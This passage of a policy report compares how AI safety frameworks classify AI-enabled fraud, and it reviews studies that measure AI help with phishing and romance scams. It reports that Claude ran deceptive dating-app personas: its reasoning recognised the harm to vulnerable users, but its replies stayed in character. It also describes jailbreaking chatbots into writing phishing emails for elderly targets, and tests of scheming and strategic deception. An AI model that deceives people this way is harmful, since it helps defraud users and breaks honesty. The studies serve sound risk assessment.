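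A conversation test could detect the first change before release. The second depends on how many criminals adopt the model, what it costs them and how quickly banks react. A developer can estimate some of this in advance, for instance by testing whether a model can manage many accounts, but can't observe the number of attempts until people use the model.

Whether monitoring is enough depends on whether the developer can act on the results. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can close accounts or add a filter within days. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious actors can bypass the safeguards on such models. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, even of a familiar kind, is therefore before release.

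Monitoring also has to detect fraud before it does harm, which would be difficult with the sudden, automated fraud in Meta's framework. Victims of a long investment scam may not realise for months that they have lost anything, so their complaints would arrive well after the money had gone.

The data are not good enough yet either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic evidence on how common or severe AI-enabled crimes are. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and people and companies often hide that they have been defrauded because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. In the OECD's incident database, monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. The rise could partly reflect greater attention to AI, and the reports also include harms other than fraud, such as deepfake pornography.

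Police and banks have much better data on fraud in general, but they often don't record whether the criminal used AI. The FBI began doing so only recently. Continuous monitoring would therefore require a new reporting system, with more than one way for victims to report fraud. A developer could still test a model for fraud risks before release and keep monitoring afterwards.

### A call from a daughter

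A single case makes the public classifications easier to compare. In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing. A man demanded $1 million for her daughter's release, then lowered the demand to $50,000. DeStefano told a US Senate subcommittee that June that people around her had helped her confirm that her daughter was safe. She paid nothing. She believed the callers had cloned her daughter's voice, but nobody has publicly shown how they produced it, which shows why AI-enabled crimes are hard to count.

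Suppose the voice was a clone. The callers did not break into a computer system and had no political aim, so what they did was neither hacking nor propaganda. The crime mixes extortion with fraud, because they made a threat based on a lie. Most classifications have a category for the call, but several have two and a few have none that clearly fits.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

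In the international report, about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarise the evidence on AI risks for governments. They have changed the category boundaries between editions.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides malicious use into four parts: harm to individuals through fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, and biological and chemical attacks. It defines fake content as AI-generated material that "depicts people or events in a way that differs from reality" for a malicious or deceptive purpose. Its examples include criminals who trick ordinary people into sending money to supposed loved ones in need, which is almost exactly what happens in the ransom call.

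Phishing appears in two of the parts. Under fake content, it is a way to obtain money or sensitive information. Under cyber offence, it is a way to get into a network before moving through it and stealing data. This division by purpose is sensible, but the experts don't apply it consistently. They classify using fake content to trick system administrators into giving out passwords as harm to individuals because, they say, it can lead to identity theft. By that reasoning, a Clorox caller using a cloned voice would be harming an individual, even though the person whose voice they cloned might lose nothing.

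In the February 2026 edition, the first part has become "AI-generated content and criminal activity". It covers fraud, extortion, defamation, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Voice clones of family members are again among the examples, so the ransom call still fits easily. The trick on system administrators also still fits easily.

The experts now exclude phishing from the section on cyberattacks. In a note to a table of threats, they place "purely social-engineering attack vectors" outside the section's scope and include them only for comparison. Yet their strongest finding about AI's contribution concerns one of these excluded threats. They judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the recent increase in phishing and deepfakes, but think its contribution to the theft of data and credentials, and to the development of attacks, was probably secondary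 to other factors.

The ransom call could also fall under manipulation in the 2026 edition, where the manipulation section no longer concerns only public opinion. The edition defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", and its examples include criminals who use social engineering to get people to send money. A parent who pays because of a cloned voice fits this definition. The section on criminal content is supposed to cover harms "other than by manipulation". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude most fraud, even though the section describes it. The cross-references between the two sections suggest that the experts accept the overlap.

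The heading also influences which remedies people consider. Because the experts group fraud with other fake content, much of their discussion is about recognising fakes. In one experiment they cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy in identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, but a label on a video doesn't help someone listening to a voice on the phone. The experts discuss blocking known malicious users' accounts in the section on cyberattacks, though it would work just as well against scammers.

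### The EU Code's two definitions

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet these duties. Its chapter on the most advanced models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four systemic risks, none of which is crime: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

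OpenAI's compliance document uses the Code's definition of cyber offence, which concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". A large phishing campaign that leads to intrusions could count, because the drafters include the scaling of attacks. The ransom call could not count, because it involves no cyberattack.

Harmful manipulation is more promising. The drafters define it as strategically distorting what people do or believe, by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and the means include deception and personalised messages. They are especially concerned about long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A cloned voice that imitates someone's child is deceptive, personalised and hard to detect, so the method fits the definition well. The target fits less well, because one parent is not a large population and "high-stakes decision-makers"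 more naturally means ministers or chief executives, though it might stretch to a finance director who can approve a payment of several million euros.

The answer may change if criminals make the same call to hundreds of thousands of families. One could reasonably say that they are then targeting a large population. The drafters give this reading some support, because they ask companies to settle doubts about the list of risks by considering how probable and severe the harm is. Their mention of fundamental rights also supports it, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property. They also refer to exploitation based on protected characteristics, which in EU law include age, so calls aimed at grandparents might qualify on that ground.

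The opposite reading is also reasonable. The definition's references to strategic distortion and democratic processes suggest a campaign with a common purpose, such as winning an election. A hundred thousand thefts have no shared aim beyond money. OpenAI's compliance document is closer to this reading, since its examples are all about politics and public opinion.

Fraud could also count as a fifth risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess the four named risks and are expected to identify others. The drafters list examples for them to consider, including risks to economic security and risks from illegal or false content. Large-scale fraud arguably belongs under both.

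Whichever route a company takes, the risk must also meet the Act's general definition of systemic risk. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. If criminals can make a convincing ransom call with a cheap voice tool and an old chatbot, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, even if many families receive such calls. Automating a hundred thousand of these conversations might still require an advanced model, and a company that wanted to include fraud would probably have to base its argument on that.

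The Code partly meets the demand for continuous monitoring, since companies that sign it agree to keep monitoring their models after release and to report serious incidents. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the European Commission's AI Office and the signatories met in July 2026 to discuss how data on real-world use could support this monitoring. Such data would reveal far more about fraud than a single test before release, if companies look for fraud in it.

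### American and British approaches

In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes a generative AI profile that lists twelve risks. NIST puts phishing, hacking and malware under Information Security, which it defines as "lowered barriers for offensive cyber capabilities". It discusses fraudulent content that impersonates other people under Information Integrity, which otherwise mainly concerns misinformation and disinformation.

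The ransom call fits better under Information Integrity, since a cloned voice is that kind of impersonation. But security professionals now count deceptive phone calls as voice phishing, and a reader who follows their usage would choose Information Security. NIST also mentions voice imitation under a third category, Intellectual Property, where it notes debates about using someone's voice without permission. That category might also apply to the call, since it imitated the daughter's voice.

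The overlap arises partly because NIST names some risks after the outcome, some after the thing at risk and some after the source, so one event can easily fall under several. This causes little trouble in a document meant to help organisations remember what could go wrong, but it would matter more if each heading had its own threshold.

NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed, which is nearly the opposite of a frontier safety framework's approach. Fraud fits that criterion well, but the profile did not give it a separate heading.

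In Britain, the AI Security Institute comes closest to having a separate crime category. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute's paper *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* sets out tests for romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, with scoring rules that the institute developed with law-enforcement experts. The paper bases its scenarios on crimes as the police encounter them and does not try to divide them into hacking and persuasion.

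The institute covers fraud and cybercrime in one programme, which avoids the boundary problem a pure fraud category would have. The ransom call falls within that programme, but these tests would not have measured it because they covered only models that produce text.

### China's framework and the academic classifications

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The first version, from September 2024, lists phishing emails and social engineering, along with password cracking and malicious code, among the ways criminals could misuse AI for cyberattacks. This is the first of the four answers, and the framework states it more plainly than any company's threshold does. It separately lists the use of AI in traditional crimes as a risk to the real world, and cognitive warfare as a risk to what people think. Version 2.0, from September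 2025, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and those that affect society more widely as a result.

Under the 2024 wording, the ransom call could count as a social engineering attack or a traditional crime. The examples of traditional crime are mostly about terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs, so fraud does not obviously belong with them. But the examples of cyberattacks mostly involve computer systems, which the callers never touched. A third entry, on realistic fake audio and video, covers the cloned voice but is more about people who can't tell what is real and fakes that defeat voice or face recognition.

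The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of AI risks compiled from existing classifications. It began in 2024 with 777 entries from 43 documents. It divides malicious uses into three subdomains. One covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and another covers disinformation and surveillance at scale. The third, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", includes impersonating a trusted person for money, so the ransom call fits easily there.

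These researchers distinguish deceiving chosen individuals from influencing a population, as others did when separating fraud from propaganda in the debate over manipulation. But their fraud subdomain also includes academic plagiarism and humiliating sexual images. The crime section of the 2026 international report is similarly mixed, covering both bullying images and fraudulent transfers, which have only fake content in common. The arguments about banks, payment data and scam workers would justify a category for fraud, which is narrower than either grouping.

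The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, classifies risks to test for them. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* assesses models on cyber offense, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. In the cyber tests, models exploit known software flaws, find vulnerable machines in a network, chain attacks and try to get past active defences. In the persuasion tests, they try to shift people's opinions on controversial topics or influence how other AI agents vote.

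Models succeeded in shifting opinions in 82% to 99% of the laboratory's attempts, but none completed a full multi-stage cyberattack. This gap shows how much a model's apparent risk depends on the heading it is tested under, though the two success rates measure such different things that they can't show persuasion is the greater danger. The ransom call would fall between these two sets of tests, closer to persuasion. The laboratory pairs strategic deception with scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goals, so that heading doesn't fit a call in which the deception is the kidnapper's.

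| Classification | Best place for the ransom call | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Harm to individuals through fake content | None obvious |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Influence and manipulation |
| EU Code of Practice | None of the four named risks, for a single call | Harmful manipulation, if the calls reach a large population; or a further risk that the company identifies |
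| NIST profile | Information Integrity | Information Security, as phishing by voice |
| UK AISI | Fraud and cybercrime | None obvious |
| China's framework, 2024 wording | Use in traditional crimes | Misuse for cyberattacks, as social engineering |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | None obvious |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Neither cyber offense nor persuasion, as tested | Persuasion and manipulation, as the nearest category |

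### Which classifications bind anyone

Of the classifications in the table, only the EU Code is directly tied to legal duties, and even it is voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a tool that helps companies show they comply with the Act. The Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't sign the Code must find another way to show that it meets the same obligations.

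The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories to the Code in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave 2 August 2026 as the date for full enforcement. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected only about five to fifteen companies to have models advanced enough for it to apply. Meta, the large developer whose own framework covers mass scams most explicitly, declined to sign in July 2025 and so has not promised to follow the Code's list.

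Companies that did sign must assess harmful manipulation, and whether they have to consider fraud as part of that depends on how broadly they read the definition. Under a narrow reading, they can leave fraud out unless they identify it as a further risk. The AI Office could probably settle the question with one sentence of guidance on whether many separate victims make up a "large population".

The other documents only inform or advise. NIST wrote its profile for voluntary use, and the British institute has no regulation to enforce, although a developer may well act on its findings. The international report recommends no particular policy, but professional advisers use it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, for example, read the 2026 edition as describing a business-crime problem and treated synthetic content as a direct threat to companies' fraud controls.

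China's framework is guidance too, but the country's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, is binding. It covers the use of telecommunications or the internet to cheat people out of property from a distance. The ransom call fits that definition whether or not the voice is cloned. The law assigns duties to phone companies, banks and internet services, which are largely the same defenders that a separate crime category would be built around.

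## The case for leaving fraud out of catastrophic-risk frameworks

Developers may not need to include fraud in a frontier safety framework if they can monitor it after release and respond to it. Someone can accept that AI-enabled fraud does a great deal of damage and still think a policy for rare, extreme harms is the wrong tool for it. OpenAI has come closest to this position since it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, and readers can use its published criteria to check the argument step by step.

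### What a common crime would cost the framework

METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reported that the developers set their thresholds where a capability would pose severe risk. OpenAI deliberately sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

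That attention takes time and computing power. When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber level, it had already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. A fraud threshold wouldn't require all of this, since many of these measures guard against what a model might do by itself. But the same company reviewers would have to examine the fraud results for every major model, leaving them less time for weapons and hacking.

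New models would also constantly cross a low fraud threshold. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, its models could already give ordinary scammers significant help by April 2025, so every stronger model since then would presumably have crossed a threshold set at that level. A test with the same result for every model can't help a company decide which release to delay. This objection applies only to a low threshold. Meta's threshold for mass scams is much higher, and Muse Spark stayed below it.

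Fraud is hard to filter out because it depends on ordinary writing. A fraudulent email asking a colleague to look at an attached invoice may be word for word the same as an honest one. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive message comes from a fraudster, and that a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 fraudulent ones and flag 9,999 honest ones. A developer that blocked every flagged request would turn away about a hundred honest requests for each fraudulent one.

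Anthropic faces a similar problem in biology, where the same research can serve medicine or weapons. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that filters can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. A developer could hardly limit email writing to trusted users.

However, including fraud in a framework doesn't have to mean restricting what models write. OpenAI accepts several kinds of safeguard for a dangerous capability, including monitoring that catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. A developer could monitor for fraud in the same way, by looking for accounts that hold thousands of romantic conversations at once, instead of training its models to refuse to write love letters.

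### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category, with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk meets five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it must meet all five, so failing one keeps it out. OpenAI hasn't published a criterion-by-criterion assessment of persuasion or fraud, so the judgments below are one reading of its definitions.

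| Criterion | OpenAI's definition, in brief | Automated spear phishing | Mass scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Met, through a later intrusion | Disputed |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly met | Disputed |
| Severe | A plausible scenario leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Met, through a later intrusion | Disputed |
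| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI | Disputed | Disputed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Met for some intrusions | Mostly failed |

Spear-phishing could plausibly cause severe harm, for example by letting an attacker into the network of a power company, who could then cause deaths. OpenAI's cyber category already covers most of that danger, however. A model could clearly help scammers steal from many people, but it is not clear that the thefts would amount to severe harm. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The FBI's figure for AI-related losses in 2025, $893 million, would have to be about 224 times as large to reach $200 billion,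 the lowest reasonable reading of that phrase. True losses are larger, because the FBI counts only what people report. OpenAI's definition doesn't say whether the damage must come from one event, though its compliance framework refers to a single incident when it gives death and damage figures. Whether mass scams qualify therefore depends on whether losses from separate victims can be added together.

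Researchers can measure phishing by sending test emails to volunteers and counting how many click, though a click is still several steps from a severe intrusion. Scams are harder to test, as the limits of Meta's five-turn conversations suggest. But a lack of good tests is an odd reason to ignore a danger, and OpenAI has a second list, its research categories, for dangers that are hard to test. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings. For these categories, it promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries of its findings where it can. OpenAI could have added fraud to this list with far less work than a full threshold would require, but it put persuasion on neither list.

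One argument for leaving fraud out is that its harms are not "net new". Criminals ran mass scams long before chatbots, and much of the evidence suggests that they have fitted AI into their old methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* likewise found long-standing tactics in OpenAI's cases from February 2026. But OpenAI's definition of "net new" also includes who causes the harm and what it costs them. An intelligence service could always research a target by hand, but a lone criminal could not do so for ten thousand employees. An old crime can also meet OpenAI's High threshold, which covers capabilities that significantly increase *existing* routes to severe harm.

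Of all the criteria, mass scams most clearly fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Their losses usually build up slowly enough for banks and platforms to intervene, which also makes Meta's version of the criterion hard to meet. A ransomware attack on a hospital, by contrast, would affect patients at once. Many scam victims never recover their money, but the criterion applies to the severe total harm rather than to each victim's loss.

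Spear phishing meets OpenAI's criteria better than mass scams do, though mainly because it leads to intrusions. Under those criteria, leaving out scams that involve no intrusion is defensible, but it isn't the only defensible choice. Meta includes mass scams, and OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's similar set. "Measurable" is the only criterion that OpenAI lists and Meta does not.

### What developers do about fraud instead

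Developers forbid fraud in their usage policies and enforce the ban with classifiers that flag likely misuse and with teams of investigators. According to SC Media, OpenAI may respond to suspected cyber misuse by blocking an answer, sending the request to a less capable model, or referring the case for enforcement. OpenAI considers how severe the misuse is and whether the user has done it before. Developers also publish threat reports about some of the operations they stop.

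These reports have covered fraud several times since 2025. That August, Anthropic (2025) described the use of AI in a romance scam bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that supplied false identities. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated case, in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia using both an AI chatbot and messages its staff wrote with ChatGPT.

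OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) shows that a general-purpose model can help with many parts of a scam business. The network, probably based near the Cambodian town of Poipet, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to translate conversations, invent dating profiles, and make images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. They also used it to draft staff announcements, and some kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, which OpenAI took as a possible sign of forced labour.

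The largest of these cases is probably the dating-app operation that Anthropic described in September 2026. An app studio in China had used Claude to build more than twenty dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Claude also played most of the people on them. During two weeks in April, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 users in the United States, who paid for messages and matches with coins bought in the app. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Real people, hired for small payments, made up about a quarter of the profiles and took the video calls when users needed convincing.

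Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day. If a human worker could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people to replace it. A large scam compound could supply that many, so this scale was possible without AI, but a small company probably could not have afforded it. This makes the "net new" criterion hard to apply to scams.

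The case also shows how difficult filtering is. Claude received what looked like instructions for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the payments nor the deception was "visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

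### What threat reports can and cannot show

Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse has happened and of how the criminals organised it, but poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and says that they aren't typical. Another Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these are only the accounts it caught. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, a total that includes political and other abuse as well as scams. A rise in reported cases could reflect more crime, better detection or a decision to publish more.

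Losses are even harder to measure. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI thinks the Cambodian network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. In some messages, the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those claims and does not know the total losses. It began investigating only after a lead from WhatsApp, which shows how much a developer may depend on the platforms where the victims are.

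A developer also sees only the activity on its own models. The dating-app studio used a different company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image-editing model for its profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several models at different stages of their work. These reports therefore can't establish that fraud is too small a problem to include in a framework.

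### Whether acting after release is enough

The main reply to the exclusion view is that these measures come too late and commit developers to too little. Investigators usually find a scam after it has started, and closing accounts may not end it. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the operator of a banned platform regained access within days. No developer has published a threshold for how much fraud would make it withdraw a model or delay the next one, and a company can change its policies without anyone else's approval.

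Companies can make these changes without notice, but outsiders can sometimes see what changed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its Model Spec, which it revised in August and again in October. The log doesn't oblige OpenAI to warn outsiders before it makes a change. Rules also protect less than a working safeguard, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

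Companies can change their frameworks too. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own by publishing a new version, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Still, critics could object to the removal of persuasion because OpenAI had published the levels it was abandoning. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice if a company became more tolerant of scams in its day-to-day enforcement.

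Defenders of exclusion answer that developers can respond to fraud late because they can observe it and correct their mistakes, for example by adding a filter the next month. A developer that underestimates a model's ability to help create a pandemic virus can't correct that mistake by closing the user's account, because the infection would still spread. OpenAI makes a related distinction in a footnote, which says that past use of its models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new and severe risks may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

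The damage a scam does is roughly its daily losses multiplied by the number of days before someone stops it. If that takes 30 days, the scam would have to cost its victims about $6.7 billion a day to reach $200 billion. No known scam operation comes close to that rate.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the fraud and can stop it. This is reasonable for a crude scam on a developer's own servers, but less so for the dating apps, where each conversation looked normal. The assumption fails for an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded. A developer that relies on stopping fraud after it starts could strengthen its case by publishing how long it takes to detect scams and how many victims they reach in the meantime. Anthropic's account of the dating apps gives the number of users for two weeks, but no starting date or estimate of what they lost.

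## How much AI improves phishing and scams

Each of the four answers depends partly on how much AI helps attackers. Phishing belongs among severe cyber risks only if AI makes intrusions noticeably easier, and leaving fraud out of a framework is easier to defend if criminals gain little from each new model. Researchers have measured parts of this uplift by sending people AI-written emails, having an AI chat with them for a week, and asking models for help with crimes. The results suggest that AI mainly reduces the effort tailored deception takes, and skilled people are sometimes still better at it.

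### The 2024 spear-phishing trial

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could run a spear-phishing campaign without human help (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*). They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and asked for their affiliation and field of work. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 25, sent each person one email, and counted how many clicked the link.

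| Group | What people received | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An existing spam message, edited until it passed spam filters | 12% |
| Human experts | One invitation to a research project, written to suit the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, based on a profile the AI had compiled online | 54% |
| AI with human checks | The same, after a person had corrected any faults | 56% |

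The AI matched the experts, but it had the advantage of writing to each person individually, using profiles that were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The experts wrote one email for everybody in their group. The trial therefore doesn't show how the AI would compare with an expert who had the same information and wrote to one person at a time.

The groups were also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the click rate with the AI working alone runs from about 35% to 71%. The participants had signed up for a study and knew that the researchers would use their details to send them targeted marketing emails, so a message about their own field may have seemed natural. People who had not signed up would probably click less often.

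An earlier trial with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), used GPT-4. The GPT-4 emails drew clicks from up to 44% of recipients, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). From this trial to the later one, the AI's best result rose by about 12 percentage points, while the human result fell by 25. People presumably did not get worse at phishing, so differences in the emails and participants must have strongly affected the results. Comparing the two trials is therefore a poor way to measure how fast AI improved.

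The 2024 figures reappear in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a newer version of the same work. It adds no second group of participants, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### Larger tests, and one on older volunteers

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test on about 7,700 people at a university, as part of its phishing training. Their system started with only email addresses. It searched the web, summarised what it found about each person and wrote the emails, using open models on the researchers' own computers.

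| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 24.2% |

Generic emails written by AI were not clearly more effective than generic emails written by people. The gain came from personalisation, which multiplied the click rate by about 2.6. This is close to the jump from 2% to 10% in the earlier illustration of how an attacker gets into a company. If people clicked independently, the chance of at least one click among 20 targets would rise from 55% to 88%.

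People were still far better than the AI at personalising emails. In this test they wrote to each recipient individually, which may be why they did better than the AI here but only matched it in 2024. The AI read only the first five search results, and the researchers did not try to optimise the attack. They regard 10.0% as a lower bound on what such a system could achieve. However, the AI had public information on only 3,310 people, so it could not target the rest, who made up more than half of the university.

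*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes another university test, which involved about 9,000 people and emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. The AI's emails performed about as well as human-written ones. This matches the newer test's result for generic emails, and suggests that better writing is unlikely to provide much uplift.

Older people are a common target of fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The researchers worked with Reuters journalists, who described the test in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and each received one to three messages. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link.

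The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether old-fashioned scam emails would have done worse. It shows that chatbots can produce emails that some older people will click on, which is a weaker finding than uplift. The test was also too small to rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta's AI drew 8 clicks from 91 messages and those from ChatGPT drew none from 33, but according to Reuters the test used only nine different emails. A chatbot may have drawn more clicks because one of its emails offered something people wanted.

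### From a click to a password

Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve people who clicked as "compromised", but none of them had given away a password or any money. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a click alone often isn't enough to break into a system, because security tools check links and block automatic downloads. The attacker usually needs the victim to do something more, such as typing a password into a fake login page.

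The 2024 trial, the test on older volunteers and the test on 7,700 people all measured success by clicks. The system used for the 9,000-person test could also record whether people entered their login details, which is closer to what an attacker needs. If a third of those who click enter a password, a 10.0% click rate becomes a 3.3% theft rate. AI's relative advantage over generic emails would stay the same if that share were equal for both. But a personalised email might attract more careful people, who click out of curiosity and then notice that the login page is wrong, and click rates would then overstate the uplift.

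Survey answers are even further removed from real losses, but they help explain why personalisation works. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write them phishing emails at four levels of personalisation. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace, and the highest included a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew every email was simulated phishing and said what they would do with it.

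Each level raised the odds that someone would say they'd click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Average convincingness rose much less, by 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Details helped when they matched a person's real work, but aroused suspicion when they were vague, wrong, or about something a colleague would never have raised by email. A system with more information about someone has more chances to get a detail wrong, which may explain why people with little or moderate public information about them clicked most in the university test.

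As emails became more personalised, people who would not click became more likely to delete them and less likely to report them. If people behave this way at work, personalisation also helps intruders because the security team hears about fewer of the failed attempts.

Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found personalised emails less suspicious. Across 35 AI-written messages, the correlation between personalisation and suspiciousness was −0.49. Like the workers' survey, this measures impressions, and people may behave differently in a crowded inbox.

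### A week of conversation with a stranger

Romance scams take weeks of conversation, so a single email can't represent them. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, their name for pig butchering. They first interviewed 145 insiders and five victims to learn how the business works. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of them survivors of trafficking, but 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as managing a compound or laundering money.

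In one scam division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The work is scripted and mostly done by text message, so the researchers think a language model could take over much of it. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to improve their wording, translate messages and draft replies. The researchers found the interviewees through charities and personal contacts, so daily use may not be as widespread in every compound.

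Every scam the insiders described still used human workers. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Senior specialists also took over to get the victim's money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Even if AI replaced most of a compound's workers, it might therefore still be unable to finish the scam.

To test the trust-building stage, the researchers had 22 volunteers exchange text messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007).

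The two percentages correspond to ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human partners' app. Because the same volunteers dealt with both partners, the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. By a standard test for paired answers, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human partners' app also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some volunteers may simply have wanted one more than the other.

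The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal jobs. Scam workers have months of practice, and many face punishment if they fail. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone money. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI is better than a professional scammer, but stronger evidence that an AI can pass as human for a week with people who have no reason to suspect it. A few volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. Once they learned one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which.

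### Automated phone calls

In a smaller test in 2024, Richard Fang, Dylan Bowman and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois gave a voice model the tools it needed for several common phone scams, such as stealing login details and making bank transfers. It completed about 36% of its attempts, at an average cost of roughly $0.75 per success. But a researcher played the victim and went along with the requests, so the trial measured whether the AI could carry out all the steps of a scam. It gives little evidence of how the AI would handle someone who was suspicious.

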